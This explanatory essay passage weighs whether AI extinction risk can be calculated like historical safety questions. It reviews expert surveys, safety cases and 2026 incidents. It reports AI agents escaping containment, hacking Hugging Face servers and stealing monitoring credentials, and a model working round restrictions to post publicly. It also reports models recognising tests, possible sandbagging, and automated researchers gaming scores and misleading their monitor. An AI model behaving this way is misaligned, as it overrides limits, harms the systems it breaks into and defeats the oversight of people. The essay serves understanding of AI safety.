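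Large financial interests already depend on AI. Axios reported in July 2026 that about 40 per cent of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI. Gradual change does not protect against gradual disempowerment, because in that account the harm comes from many separate decisions to rely on AI, each of which may look reasonable.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it is no better as an argument than blaming the fear of AI on films.

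Optimists about AI risk have no calculation that settles the question either. The physicists who considered whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere would not have been reassured just to know that burning air would lose some energy. They also needed to compare the loss with the gain. Slow adoption and cautious institutions are plausible obstacles to an AI catastrophe, but there is no agreed way to tell whether they are strong enough to stop one. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* suggests ordinary rules for most uses of AI and much stricter measures for extreme ones, such as independent audits and the ability to shut a system down. That is sensible policy under uncertainty, though it assumes that people can recognise an extreme use in time.

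### Is recombinant DNA the closest case?

Of the three settled cases, recombinant DNA resembles AI most. The biologists had no theory that could rule out a disaster and no single event to rule out. They began with strict containment and relaxed it as evidence accumulated, which is roughly what many people now recommend for AI. The subject of AI may not allow a calculation like the one in LA-602, the physicists' 1946 report on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

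But AI lacks the safeguard that gave the biologists most of their reassurance. They could use a bacterium too weak to survive outside the laboratory, because a weak host still copies DNA perfectly well. AI companies sell ability, and much of what makes a system useful could also make it dangerous, so weakening a system to make it safer would defeat the purpose of building it.

The biologists could also draw on specialists in infectious disease, who already understood how epidemics start. Nobody has comparable experience with systems more capable than people. A long safety record is also less useful for predicting the risk from later AI systems. A hundred million harmless cloning experiments are good evidence about the next similar experiment, but as many harmless conversations with one chatbot are little evidence about a later system that can do far more.

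AI also differs from the settled cases in how easily it can be controlled. Parson argues that knowledge was weak in the recombinant DNA and collider cases but control was strong, because public agencies paid for most of the research and the researchers formed small, close networks. He places AI among technologies that people define so loosely that both knowledge and control are weak. His view is now partly out of date, because a few companies with enormous data centres build the most capable systems, which makes them easier to watch. But open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are catching up with those systems. AI companies have also released their systems to the public while people are still arguing about safety, whereas biologists kept their experiments inside laboratories during their own safety debate.

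AI in 2026 looks most like recombinant DNA in 1974, when specialists were worried and had little evidence, and much less like recombinant DNA after the question was settled. An observer in 1974 could not have known how that fear would turn out. The resemblance is a reason to use the biologists' method of starting cautiously and adjusting, but not to predict the same result.

### The ignition analogy in 2026

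People can easily misuse the physics case, and a correction can go too far. Both happened in a dispute over Alex Zhao's comment on the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. Zhao thought American companies could probably coordinate, but he feared that competition with China would lead to gambles like the one he thought was taken with the Trinity test.

A critic who had worked through LA-602 replied online that the only certainly true part of Zhao's Trinity story is its start, when someone raised the fear that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The scene in which Oppenheimer tells General Groves that the chances are "near zero" comes from a 2023 film and is at best a dramatisation. The critic considered it entirely false that the physicists ran the test without knowing whether everyone would die. The feared reaction was also different from ordinary burning, which releases about one electronvolt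 per atom, while the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei would release millions.

Most of this is right, and the physicists' case is now stronger than it looked in 1946. Later measurements suggest that the cross section for nitrogen fusion probably never exceeds 1 barn, half of what they had assumed. This halves the energy gained and leaves the loss unchanged, so the smallest safety margin, the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, rises from about 1.6 to more than 3.

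But the critic also wrote that the physicists had found the probability to be zero “with reasonable certainty”, citing mainly a report that was written a year after the test and called for more work. More accurately, the physicists had calculated the danger beforehand, were very confident that there was none, and went ahead with a cautious guess in place of one important measurement.

This version supports Zhao's point less than he wanted. The scientists were in a race and some doubt remained, but they had good reason to trust their calculation, and their leader reportedly preferred losing the war to taking a real risk of ending humanity. Zhao's worry about competition doesn't depend on the ignition story. When Axios reported his comment, it kept the comparison with the Manhattan Project and the fear of falling behind but left out the burning atmosphere.

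The critic concluded instead that people assessing AI should copy the physicists' policy of exaggerating the danger wherever they were unsure. This is a good habit, but it reassured the physicists only because they found that the reaction would die out even under their exaggerated assumptions. Nobody has yet found an equivalent limit for AI.

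## Who are the specialists on AI extinction risk, and do they know more than careful outsiders?

Nobody can yet calculate the chance that AI will cause human extinction, so anyone who wants an estimate has to rely partly on other people's judgement. In 1942, nuclear physicists were the obvious people to ask whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. For AI, the candidates include the researchers who build the systems, a smaller group who study how AI might cause a catastrophe, and generalists with good records as forecasters. These groups disagree, and an outsider can't just pick the one whose answer sounds right, because that assumes the outsider already roughly knows the answer.

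### How can an outsider recognise an expert?

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts* (2001) how a layperson can reasonably choose between experts who disagree. He suggested looking at how well they answer each other's arguments, how many other experts agree with them, what their credentials are, what they stand to gain, and how often they have been right before.

Counting the experts on each side is less informative than it looks. Suppose an expert, X, is three times as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false. Someone who starts at even odds and learns that X believes the claim should put its chance at 3 in 4. If a second expert, Y, agrees, the odds rise by a factor of

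P(Y agrees with X | the claim is true) / P(Y agrees with X | the claim is false)

If Y is as reliable as X and worked independently, this factor is 3, and the chance rises to 9 in 10. If Y adopts X's opinions, both probabilities are 1 and the chance stays at 3 in 4. It also stays there if Y agrees with X 80 per cent of the time whether X is right or wrong. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, finds Goldman's examples of worthless agreement unconvincing, because followers may be good at choosing whom to follow. But Goldman's point still matters for AI, because many people who sign warnings have read the same few authors, and so have many who dismiss the warnings.

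Outsiders can check specialists' interests more easily. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. He thinks track records may be the best evidence. A layperson can't check in advance a forecast of an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. Nobody could confirm a forecast of extinction afterwards, so outsiders have to judge the forecasters by their answers to other questions.

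The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting bad intuitions when he wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) with Gary Klein, a psychologist who had studied good ones. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the subject is regular enough to offer reliable clues and the expert has had plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions, and some can recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests detect it. People who forecast politics many years ahead meet neither. Kahneman and Klein also warn that someone can be skilled at one task and unskilled at a closely related one, while feeling equally confident about both.

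### Who passes these tests?

Kahneman and Klein cite a list of professions with real expertise that includes physicists. Nuclear physicists had years of experiments that quickly showed them when they were wrong. None of them had ever seen air burn by fusion, but they could calculate whether it would, so they didn't rely on intuition. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for trusting intuition matter more for AI, where the estimates are mostly unaided judgements.

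Machine-learning researchers, who develop the methods by which AI systems learn from data, get fast feedback on some questions, such as whether a change in training improves a system's performance. They have had no feedback on whether people can keep control of a system more capable than they are. Many also know little about the argument that people might lose control. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that only 21 per cent of 111 AI experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown. The experts who knew least about such ideas were the least worried.

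That result is a reason to give less weight to experts who dismiss the argument without having examined it. But it doesn't show that ignorance makes people complacent, because people who find an argument silly don't usually study its vocabulary. Astronomers, for example, know fewer astrological terms than believers in astrology do.

People who study AI risk know the argument and the objections to it far better than careful outsiders do. Goldman allows that someone can be an expert in a weak sense if they know the evidence on a question and what others think of it, even if their own answer is wrong. AI-risk researchers are clearly experts in this sense. They also get some feedback from testing existing systems, for instance to see whether the systems deceive their users. But people disagree about whether these results carry over to much more capable systems.

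Goldman's signs give an outsider little help in choosing between experts on AI risk, because both sides include people with excellent credentials and something to gain. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that such signs won't reliably leave a layperson with a better-justified opinion whenever experts disagree, though that may be too pessimistic as a general claim.

### The 2022 tournament

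From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran a contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 169 participants were *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, and most of the others worked on particular dangers such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and finally joined mixed groups and forecast again. They typically spent dozens of hours on the contest.

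According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped to combine the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' judgement and reach estimates both groups could accept, but they did not succeed. The AI specialists' median chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. For a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the specialists' median was 12 per cent and the superforecasters' was about 2 per cent.

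Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely moved either side, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. They find this puzzling if people were weighing the evidence impartially, but less so if people were looking for evidence to support what they already thought. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, when events could soon prove them wrong. We would also expect this pattern from someone who sincerely thinks the danger is decades away. Karger and colleagues also found that the same people overestimated how worried everyone else was, which is harder to excuse.

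The institute then tried a smaller experiment with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Even the answer to one of the best questions would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that a lack of information couldn't explain the disagreement, because participants had seen a lot of new information and changed their minds very little.

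The two groups were much closer about the distant future. Asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as extinction or a large fall in population, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. So the sceptics largely doubted that the harm would come this century, rather than rejecting the whole argument.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Their track records therefore give an outsider little reason to prefer either group. But the questions also covered subjects such as renewable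 energy and nuclear weapons, so overall accuracy is an imperfect measure of who understands AI. The results also cover only three years, which makes them an imperfect guide to accuracy over eighty.

The institute also surveys a panel of experts about AI. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), a critical online post, quotes some of the results. On average, the experts gave a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI would outcompete any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer by itself. They gave a 28 per cent chance of slow progress, in which AI would be a useful assistant but would not transform society. These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, so they don't show how dangerous the panel thinks it is.

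The wording of such questions can matter a great deal. The same critic points out that different wording changed people's answers in an earlier institute survey on existential risk.

### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts ran a much larger survey of 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and Katja Grace and colleagues published it the following year. Of these researchers, 1,321 gave a probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or “similarly permanent and severe disempowerment”. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean 16.2 per cent. They disagreed widely. Half of those who answered gave 5 per cent or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27 per cent to produce that mean.

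The survey also asked how good or bad it would be if AI came to outperform people at every task. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for halting the race to build such systems, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a one in ten chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

These numbers aren't directly comparable with the tournament's, because AI Impacts asked about disempowerment as well as extinction and set no deadline. Both differences should raise the estimates.

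### Why are the specialists more worried?

When outsiders such as Walter Wagner warned that particle colliders could cause a disaster, physicists reassured them. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists gave higher odds of disaster than the outsiders did. This reversal is partly due to who counts as a specialist. The collider physicists specialised in particle physics rather than in collider disasters, whereas the tournament recruited people who worked on the dangers themselves. The machine-learning researchers in AI Impacts' survey are closer to the physicists in this respect, but their median estimate of 5 per cent is still far less reassuring than what the physicists said.

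Outsiders aren't always less worried about AI than specialists. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, members of the audience answered a slightly modified version of AI Impacts' question, with a median answer of between 40 and 60 per cent. They had chosen to attend, so we can't infer much about the public from their answers, but the result does show how much an estimate depends on who gives it.

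The same kind of self-selection could explain some of the specialists' pessimism. Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 students find the argument for AI risk convincing, and one in ten of them goes on to study it professionally. If only one in a thousand of the other 99,000 does so, the field will have 100 believers and 99 doubters. About half its members will then believe an argument that convinced one student in a hundred, whether or not the argument is right. In the tournament, specialists were generally more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, as we would expect if people tend to study the dangers that worry them.

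Self-selection is a weaker explanation for the machine-learning researchers' concern, since most of them entered the field to build AI rather than to warn about it. Worried researchers may have been more willing to answer the survey, but that bias would have to be strong to raise a negligible median estimate to 5 per cent. Self-selection also affects physicists, since someone who thinks colliders might destroy the Earth is unlikely to spend a career building them.

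The specialists may also know something that the superforecasters don't. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on political and economic questions that were settled within a year or so, and few had technical training in AI. In dozens of hours of discussion, specialists can pass on facts and arguments, but not the feel for a subject that comes from years of working on it, which could explain why they failed to persuade the superforecasters. However, by Kahneman and Klein's conditions, nobody has yet had enough practice to develop a reliable feel for AI systems more capable than people.

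Real knowledge and self-selection probably both contribute, and none of these surveys can separate them. A better test would be to teach sceptical generalists machine learning for a year or two and see whether their estimates rose.

### Does the argument need specialist knowledge?

Some people think the argument about AI is a matter for specialists, like the behaviour of very hot nitrogen. On this view, outsiders reason from loose comparisons with evolution or chess and can't tell when those comparisons fail. The physicist who blogged about black holes missed a simple step, even though he knew far more about physics than most people who argue about AI know about machine learning.

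Others think anyone careful can judge the risk. Long before modern machine learning existed, Alan Turing expected machines to take control, so the argument can't depend on the details of that technology. The most eminent specialists also disagree, which they shouldn't if technical knowledge settled the question. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for research behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could be catastrophic, while LeCun dismisses the danger.

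Each answer is right about different steps of the argument, as the table shows.

| Step | What a careful outsider can judge | What needs a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Companies may build AI more capable than people at almost everything | Whether they are trying, and how much recent systems have improved | Whether present methods can get that far (machine learning) |
| The system may pursue goals its makers didn't intend | That good behaviour in training doesn't prove good aims | How training shapes a system's aims, and whether tests can reveal them (machine learning) |
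| It would gather resources and resist shutdown | That both would help with almost any goal | Whether trained systems pursue goals consistently enough for this to matter (machine learning) |
| People would fail to stop it | That better planning is an advantage | How much it helps against defended networks, laboratories and armies (computer security, biology, military planning) |
| Everyone would die | That people depend on land, food and a tolerable climate | Whether any route could reach every human population (biology, agriculture, nuclear weapons) |

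Machine-learning researchers deserve the most deference on the first three steps, especially on how training works, but they have no special authority on the last two. Hinton can't infer how an epidemic would spread from what he knows about neural networks, and a biologist who thinks a lethal virus is hard to make may know nothing about what future AI systems will be able to do. An overall probability of extinction combines all five steps, so anyone who gives one is at least partly outside their own field.

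An outsider with no technical training can still notice that an argument is circular, or that two experts who seem to disagree are discussing different dates. But on the second step in particular, general reasoning can show only that things could go wrong, not how often they will, and the size of the risk depends heavily on how often they do.

### What does the disagreement mean?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat the disagreement among AI scientists as a danger sign. In *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their book on AI risk, they argue that specialists in a mature technical field don't disagree this widely about what a machine will do. An immature field is usually reassuring, because people can't build a technology they don't understand. Physicists had to understand nuclei in detail before they could make a bomb. But AI companies train systems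 without understanding how they work inside, so the systems can become powerful while the science remains immature. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to physicists who could grow ever larger bombs while still arguing about how they worked.

The field's immaturity is a good reason not to find the specialists' disagreement comforting, but it isn't evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty that superhuman AI would kill everyone. It should make people less sure of every forecast, including theirs. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the disagreement doesn't prove their case, and they advise readers to judge the arguments for themselves. They also say that roughly 100 out of 100 Manhattan Project scientists would have called global nuclear war a serious risk of catastrophe. That is a weak comparison, because the effects of exploding thousands of bombs over cities are much easier to foresee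 than the aims of a machine nobody has built. Teller's question about whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere is a closer comparison, and physicists could resolve it because they had a theory to calculate with.

Sceptics instead conclude from the same facts that there is no expertise here to defer to. Price quotes a 2023 *Washington Post* article that called extinction from AI “a purely hypothetical risk”, and critics in it who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the case more carefully in 2024. They argued that a forecaster can justify a probability with a record of similar events or with a tested theory, and that extinction from AI has neither. In their view, the estimates are guesses that look more precise than they are, and governments shouldn't base policy on them.

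Kahneman and Klein's conditions support much of this. They use long-range political forecasting as their standard example of a task that nobody can do well, based partly on a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later helped run the 2022 tournament. Tetlock found that experienced political experts were no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Predicting how people and advanced AI will interact over 75 years looks at least as hard.

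But a lack of expertise doesn't make the risk small. If the sceptics are right that nobody can forecast this well, the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is as much a guess as the specialists' 3 per cent. And if Price is right that we need stronger evidence before ignoring worse disasters, the sceptics' argument doesn't justify ignoring this danger.

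## What comes closest to a safety calculation for AI, and what has it shown?

When forecasters disagree, a calculation can make their reputations matter less. A physicist who doubted LA-602 could redo the calculations, at least once the report was public. AI companies and their critics have proposed several substitutes for such a calculation. Much evidence also emerged in 2026 about whether present AI systems stay within the limits people set for them, which is a much narrower question than whether AI could cause human extinction. An agent that escapes from a test until someone shuts it down has not come close to causing extinction, and a system that stays within its limits is weak evidence about how a far more capable successor would behave.

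### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark follows the physicists most closely with his "Compton constant", the calculated probability of losing control of a superintelligent system. In PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, he argues that it isn't enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". He wants several companies to agree on a method, which he thinks would create political pressure to act on the results. Tegmark calculated a 90 per cent chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten human existence, according to the Guardian report that News Sniffer copied.

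The name "Compton constant" is unfortunate, because Compton's figure of three in a million was probably never calculated. Unlike the physicists' comparison of energy gained and lost, a Compton constant would require figures nobody can yet measure, such as how often people would notice that a much cleverer system was deceiving them. Trying to calculate it would still make companies state their assumptions, which critics could then challenge one by one.

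### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already write them. The main claim rests on smaller claims, each with its own evidence, so a critic can see which part is weak. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute proposed that AI developers use safety cases to show that their systems meet their own safety thresholds. Anthropic published sketches of safety cases in 2024. It thought that a mathematical guarantee was probably infeasible and that a safety case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe.

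On 28 September 2026, after a summer of incidents, OpenAI went further and argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a system for good results. OpenAI called full safety cases an “aspirational north star” and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors would be hard, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

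Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, test the barriers around the models and monitor what the models do. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, training would stop automatically. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines don't cover a model's later use, inside or outside the company.

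Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, is now examining OpenAI's models. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reprints the four claims it will assess:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model did attempt it, people could detect the reasoning behind it.

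These claims are specific enough to investigate, which is progress. But the evidence for the second and third depends heavily on the fourth, because finding no subversion in tests or in use is much less reassuring if a model can hide its reasoning. In the strangelet case, a disaster required all four conditions, so strong evidence against any one was enough, whereas here one false claim can weaken the evidence for the others.

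*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares the safety cases AI researchers have sketched with established practice in safety engineering and finds significant limitations. AI researchers also lack the kind of tested theory that engineers in older fields can cite as evidence.

### What does a "low" risk rating mean?

Developers also publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model, and sometimes longer risk reports that defend an overall rating. Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report of October 2025 considered whether its model Claude Opus 4 might act against people's intentions in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic rated the risk very low but not completely negligible. It had found no sign that the model consistently pursued dangerous goals, and it thought the model could not reliably carry out complex sabotage unnoticed. It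 also expected monitoring and ordinary working practices to catch some attempts. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed the report and agreed with the rating, though not with all the reasoning.

The "very low" rating is a considered judgement, not the result of a formula. Two careful readers could accept all the evidence and still attach different probabilities to the rating. It also applies to only one model, and some of the reasons behind it weaken as models improve.

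Californian and European rules now govern some of these assessments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses catastrophic risks under those rules. The process applies to models OpenAI has released, but only in some cases to models it uses internally. The worst incidents of 2026 took place during internal use.

### Systems too weak to cause a catastrophe

A developer can also argue that a model lacks the ability to do great harm. This argument comes closest to a worst-case bound, because a model that can't plan an attack won't carry one out, even if its aims are as harmful as possible.

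OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and one with "Critical" capability could open new routes. A model that reaches either threshold needs additional safeguards. Testing could miss such a model, though, because it might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI said it was still developing advanced tests for sandbagging.

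The larger problem is that this argument works only while models are too weak to be dangerous, whereas the physicists' result about burning air holds permanently. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that a new model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It confirmed the rating on 1 September. After that, OpenAI could no longer make the argument about its strongest model in cybersecurity and had to rely on its safeguards instead.

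InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed common standards to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed each limit. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control even of a system with the right aims if its abilities went too far beyond what they could understand.

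Rainer Plaga made a similar request when he asked CERN to raise the collider's energy in small steps, but physicists already had an agreed scale for energy. OpenAI suggests basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. Even a perfect scale would measure only how capable a model was, and someone would still have to work out at what level the danger began.

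### How do these compare with the physicists' papers?

| Candidate | Result | Worst-case bound | Tested theory | Independent assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LA-602 | Ratio of energy lost to energy gained | Yes | Mostly | No, and secret for decades |
| Collider papers of 2008 | Limits from the Earth and stars | Yes, for black holes physicists could calculate | Partly | Partly, and anyone could check them |
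| Compton constant | Probability of losing control | No | No | None required so far |
| AI safety case | Argument with evidence | No, though it is the ideal | No | A few, with restricted access |
| Risk report | Rating in words | No | No | Sometimes |
| Capability test | Above or below a threshold | Partly, until models improve | No | Sometimes |

AI safety assessment compares better on independence than one might expect, since insiders wrote LA-602 and made up most of the team behind CERN's 2008 review. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.

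But their access is limited. Altman had promised outside researchers “employee level” access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can say when these restrictions have affected its conclusions.

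Outsiders can check the collider papers by hand with some astronomical data, but checking OpenAI's safety cases requires access to its models and records. The public therefore has to trust a few assessors whom OpenAI chose.

### Did containment hold in 2026?

The biologists of the 1970s had no calculation, so they relied on containment and on tests of whether K-12 could survive outside the laboratory. AI developers have begun to collect evidence of this kind, and much of what they found in 2026 was bad.

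OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the best-known failure. In July, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. The models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to a powerful research model it had never released.

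The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They could also read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

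The stolen monitoring credentials matter for any safety case that relies on several layers of protection. If three layers each fail one time in ten, and their failures are unrelated, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But an agent that escapes from one layer and finds the credentials for another makes the second failure more likely. The chance that all three fail could then be much closer to one in ten, and nobody can calculate it from the reliability of each layer alone.

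METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, published a 91-page analysis of the incident. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes many of the key events, but they couldn't independently judge what happened before or after it.

In September another research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its defences and fixed the flaws they found. Later that month METR and Redwood disclosed that their earlier review had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could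 have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that he says show a “loss of control”. In arguments about extinction, that phrase usually means that people can no longer stop the system, but OpenAI stopped these agents, changed its defences and restarted training under new rules. The incidents are strong evidence that containment was poor and that capable agents will sometimes cross boundaries to complete a task, but much weaker evidence that a system could keep acting for months while governments and companies tried to shut it down.

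In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm, so it depends heavily on containment and monitoring during training. It now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access. Unlike the E. coli strain K-12, OpenAI's models can look for gaps in the barriers around them.

### Can developers trust their tests?

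A few days after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes another failure that OpenAI's tests had missed. It involved a research model designed to work alone for long periods. OpenAI had told the model to post some results only to an internal Slack channel, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a public post on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions to post there. Earlier models had given up when they met the same barrier.

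So the earlier models' good behaviour had depended partly on their lack of persistence. This is direct evidence that safety tests on a weak system may not apply to a stronger one, although the harm here was small. OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. But it replayed only a small set, and the model didn't always attempt the same thing again.

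Tests are also less useful if models recognise them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham and colleagues, 2025) measured this by showing models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. This figure measures something different from the 83 per cent, and it is a minimum because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

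Testing can still catch a dangerous model that recognises only some tests. Suppose the model has an 80 per cent chance of recognising each test, and gives itself away whenever it doesn't. It would get through ten unrelated tests about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰), and through fifty only about once in 70,000. But real tests tend to resemble one another, so a model that recognises one may recognise most of them. A cautious model could also behave well whenever it was unsure whether it was being tested.

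The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. OpenAI's September guidelines ask developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set levels at which training must stop. That is a sensible precaution, but its value depends on how well researchers can detect when a model recognises a test without saying so.

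### What automated safety researchers achieved

Anthropic published an encouraging study in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, power seeking and flattery at the expense of truth. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small model, tried them and shared the results. They could see their scores but not the test questions.

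Chen and colleagues measured success on each benchmark by how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents made progress on all ten failures, closing 26 to 96 per cent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. For example, a method that raised a model's rate of honest answers from 40 to 91 per cent would close 51 of the 60 missing points, or 85 per cent of the gap. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

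The agents beat the best ideas from 28 human safety researchers on all seven failures the researchers had proposed ideas for. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Choosing the best of so many noisy scores also makes the agents' result look somewhat better than it is.

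Anthropic's claim that the fixes didn't degrade the models' other abilities is too strong. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The study's check would usually detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points, so it could rule out a collapse but not a moderate loss.

The small models had between 2 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), far fewer than the strongest systems. Chen and colleagues therefore also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 per cent of the gap, while the version Anthropic released after full training closed 72 per cent. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes each generation of AI can help make the next one safe. But Opus 4.8 was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, and the fear is mainly about systems far more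 capable than whoever is supervising them.

Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating by the automated researchers in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents reran the same method to get a better score by chance, but eight tried to mislead the monitor that approved their plans. None of the study's reported results came from the cheating. However, the monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8, and the agents made little effort to avoid detection.

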